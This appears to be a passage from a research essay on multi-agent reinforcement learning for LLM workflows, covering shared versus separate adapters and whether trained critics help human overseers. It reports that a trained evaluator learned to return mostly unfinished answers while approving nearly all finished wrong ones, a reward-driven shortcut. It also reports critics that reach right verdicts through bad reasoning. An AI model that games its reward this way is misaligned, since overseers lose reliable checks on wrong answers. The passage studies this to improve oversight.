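Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared shared and separate weights more directly. They trained small Qwen3 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen base model. In one of their three workflows, a generator answered a question and an evaluator gave a verdict and a critique. The generator tried again unless the verdict was "correct". Both roles earned a reward when the final answer was right. The two roles either shared an adapter or had one each.

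Across the three workflows, separate adapters learned faster than a shared one in nearly every matched pair and usually reached a higher peak. This was partly a side effect of how the training software weights outputs. On mathematics, outputs from roles that only judge or select answers are much shorter than those from roles that solve problems. Averaging over each output's length gave the short outputs an outsized share of the updates, so the problem-solving roles learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues corrected the balance in one run, the shared adapter learned almost as fast as separate ones and peaked at about the same level. Sharing weights may therefore have little effect on learning speed or peak performance if developers get this balance right.

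The evaluator learned to send back mostly answers that had hit the length limit, which is more worrying for oversight. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model with separate adapters, it sent back 683 of 756 unfinished wrong answers but only 2 of 99 finished ones. At that size and at 4 billion parameters, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator.

A human judge can see that an answer breaks off in the middle, but needs help with wrong answers that are finished, and this evaluator approved nearly all of those. The evaluator had its own weights, so weight sharing can't be the reason. The reward is a more likely cause, because it rewarded better final answers, and another attempt could most easily improve the unfinished ones. Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and nobody used the critiques to judge answers.

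### What better verdicts are worth to a person

The critics in these studies generally judged answers more accurately when developers rewarded them for correct verdicts, as in *Critique-RL*. Accurate verdicts can help a person even without a good explanation. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are flawed, and a judge has time to study only 30 answers. Choosing at random, the judge would study 9 flawed answers on average. If a critic that is right 70% of the time rejected 30 answers, 15 of them flawed, the judge could study those 30 instead and see 15 flawed answers.

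A critic that approved all 100 answers would be just as accurate, though, and no help at all.

A judge who accepts the verdicts without question may not benefit either. After being trained to check answers, Chen and colleagues' largest model correctly judged 69.5% of another model's solutions. A person who is right 75% of the time alone would do worse by deferring to it. To do better than either would alone, the person must recognize when the critic is wrong, and a verdict without an explanation gives them little help with that.

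Human overseers need an explanation they can check, and better verdicts don't guarantee one. Tang and colleagues' critic often reached correct verdicts through bad reasoning, while DeepSeek's second check improved the verifier's explanations without making its scores more accurate. I expect DeepSeek's approach to help people more than rewarding verdicts alone, but this needs to be tested with human judges. DeepSeek's annotation process would suit such a test. Mathematicians could first establish the flaws in a set of proofs, and then some annotators could score those proofs with the verifier's analyses and others without them.
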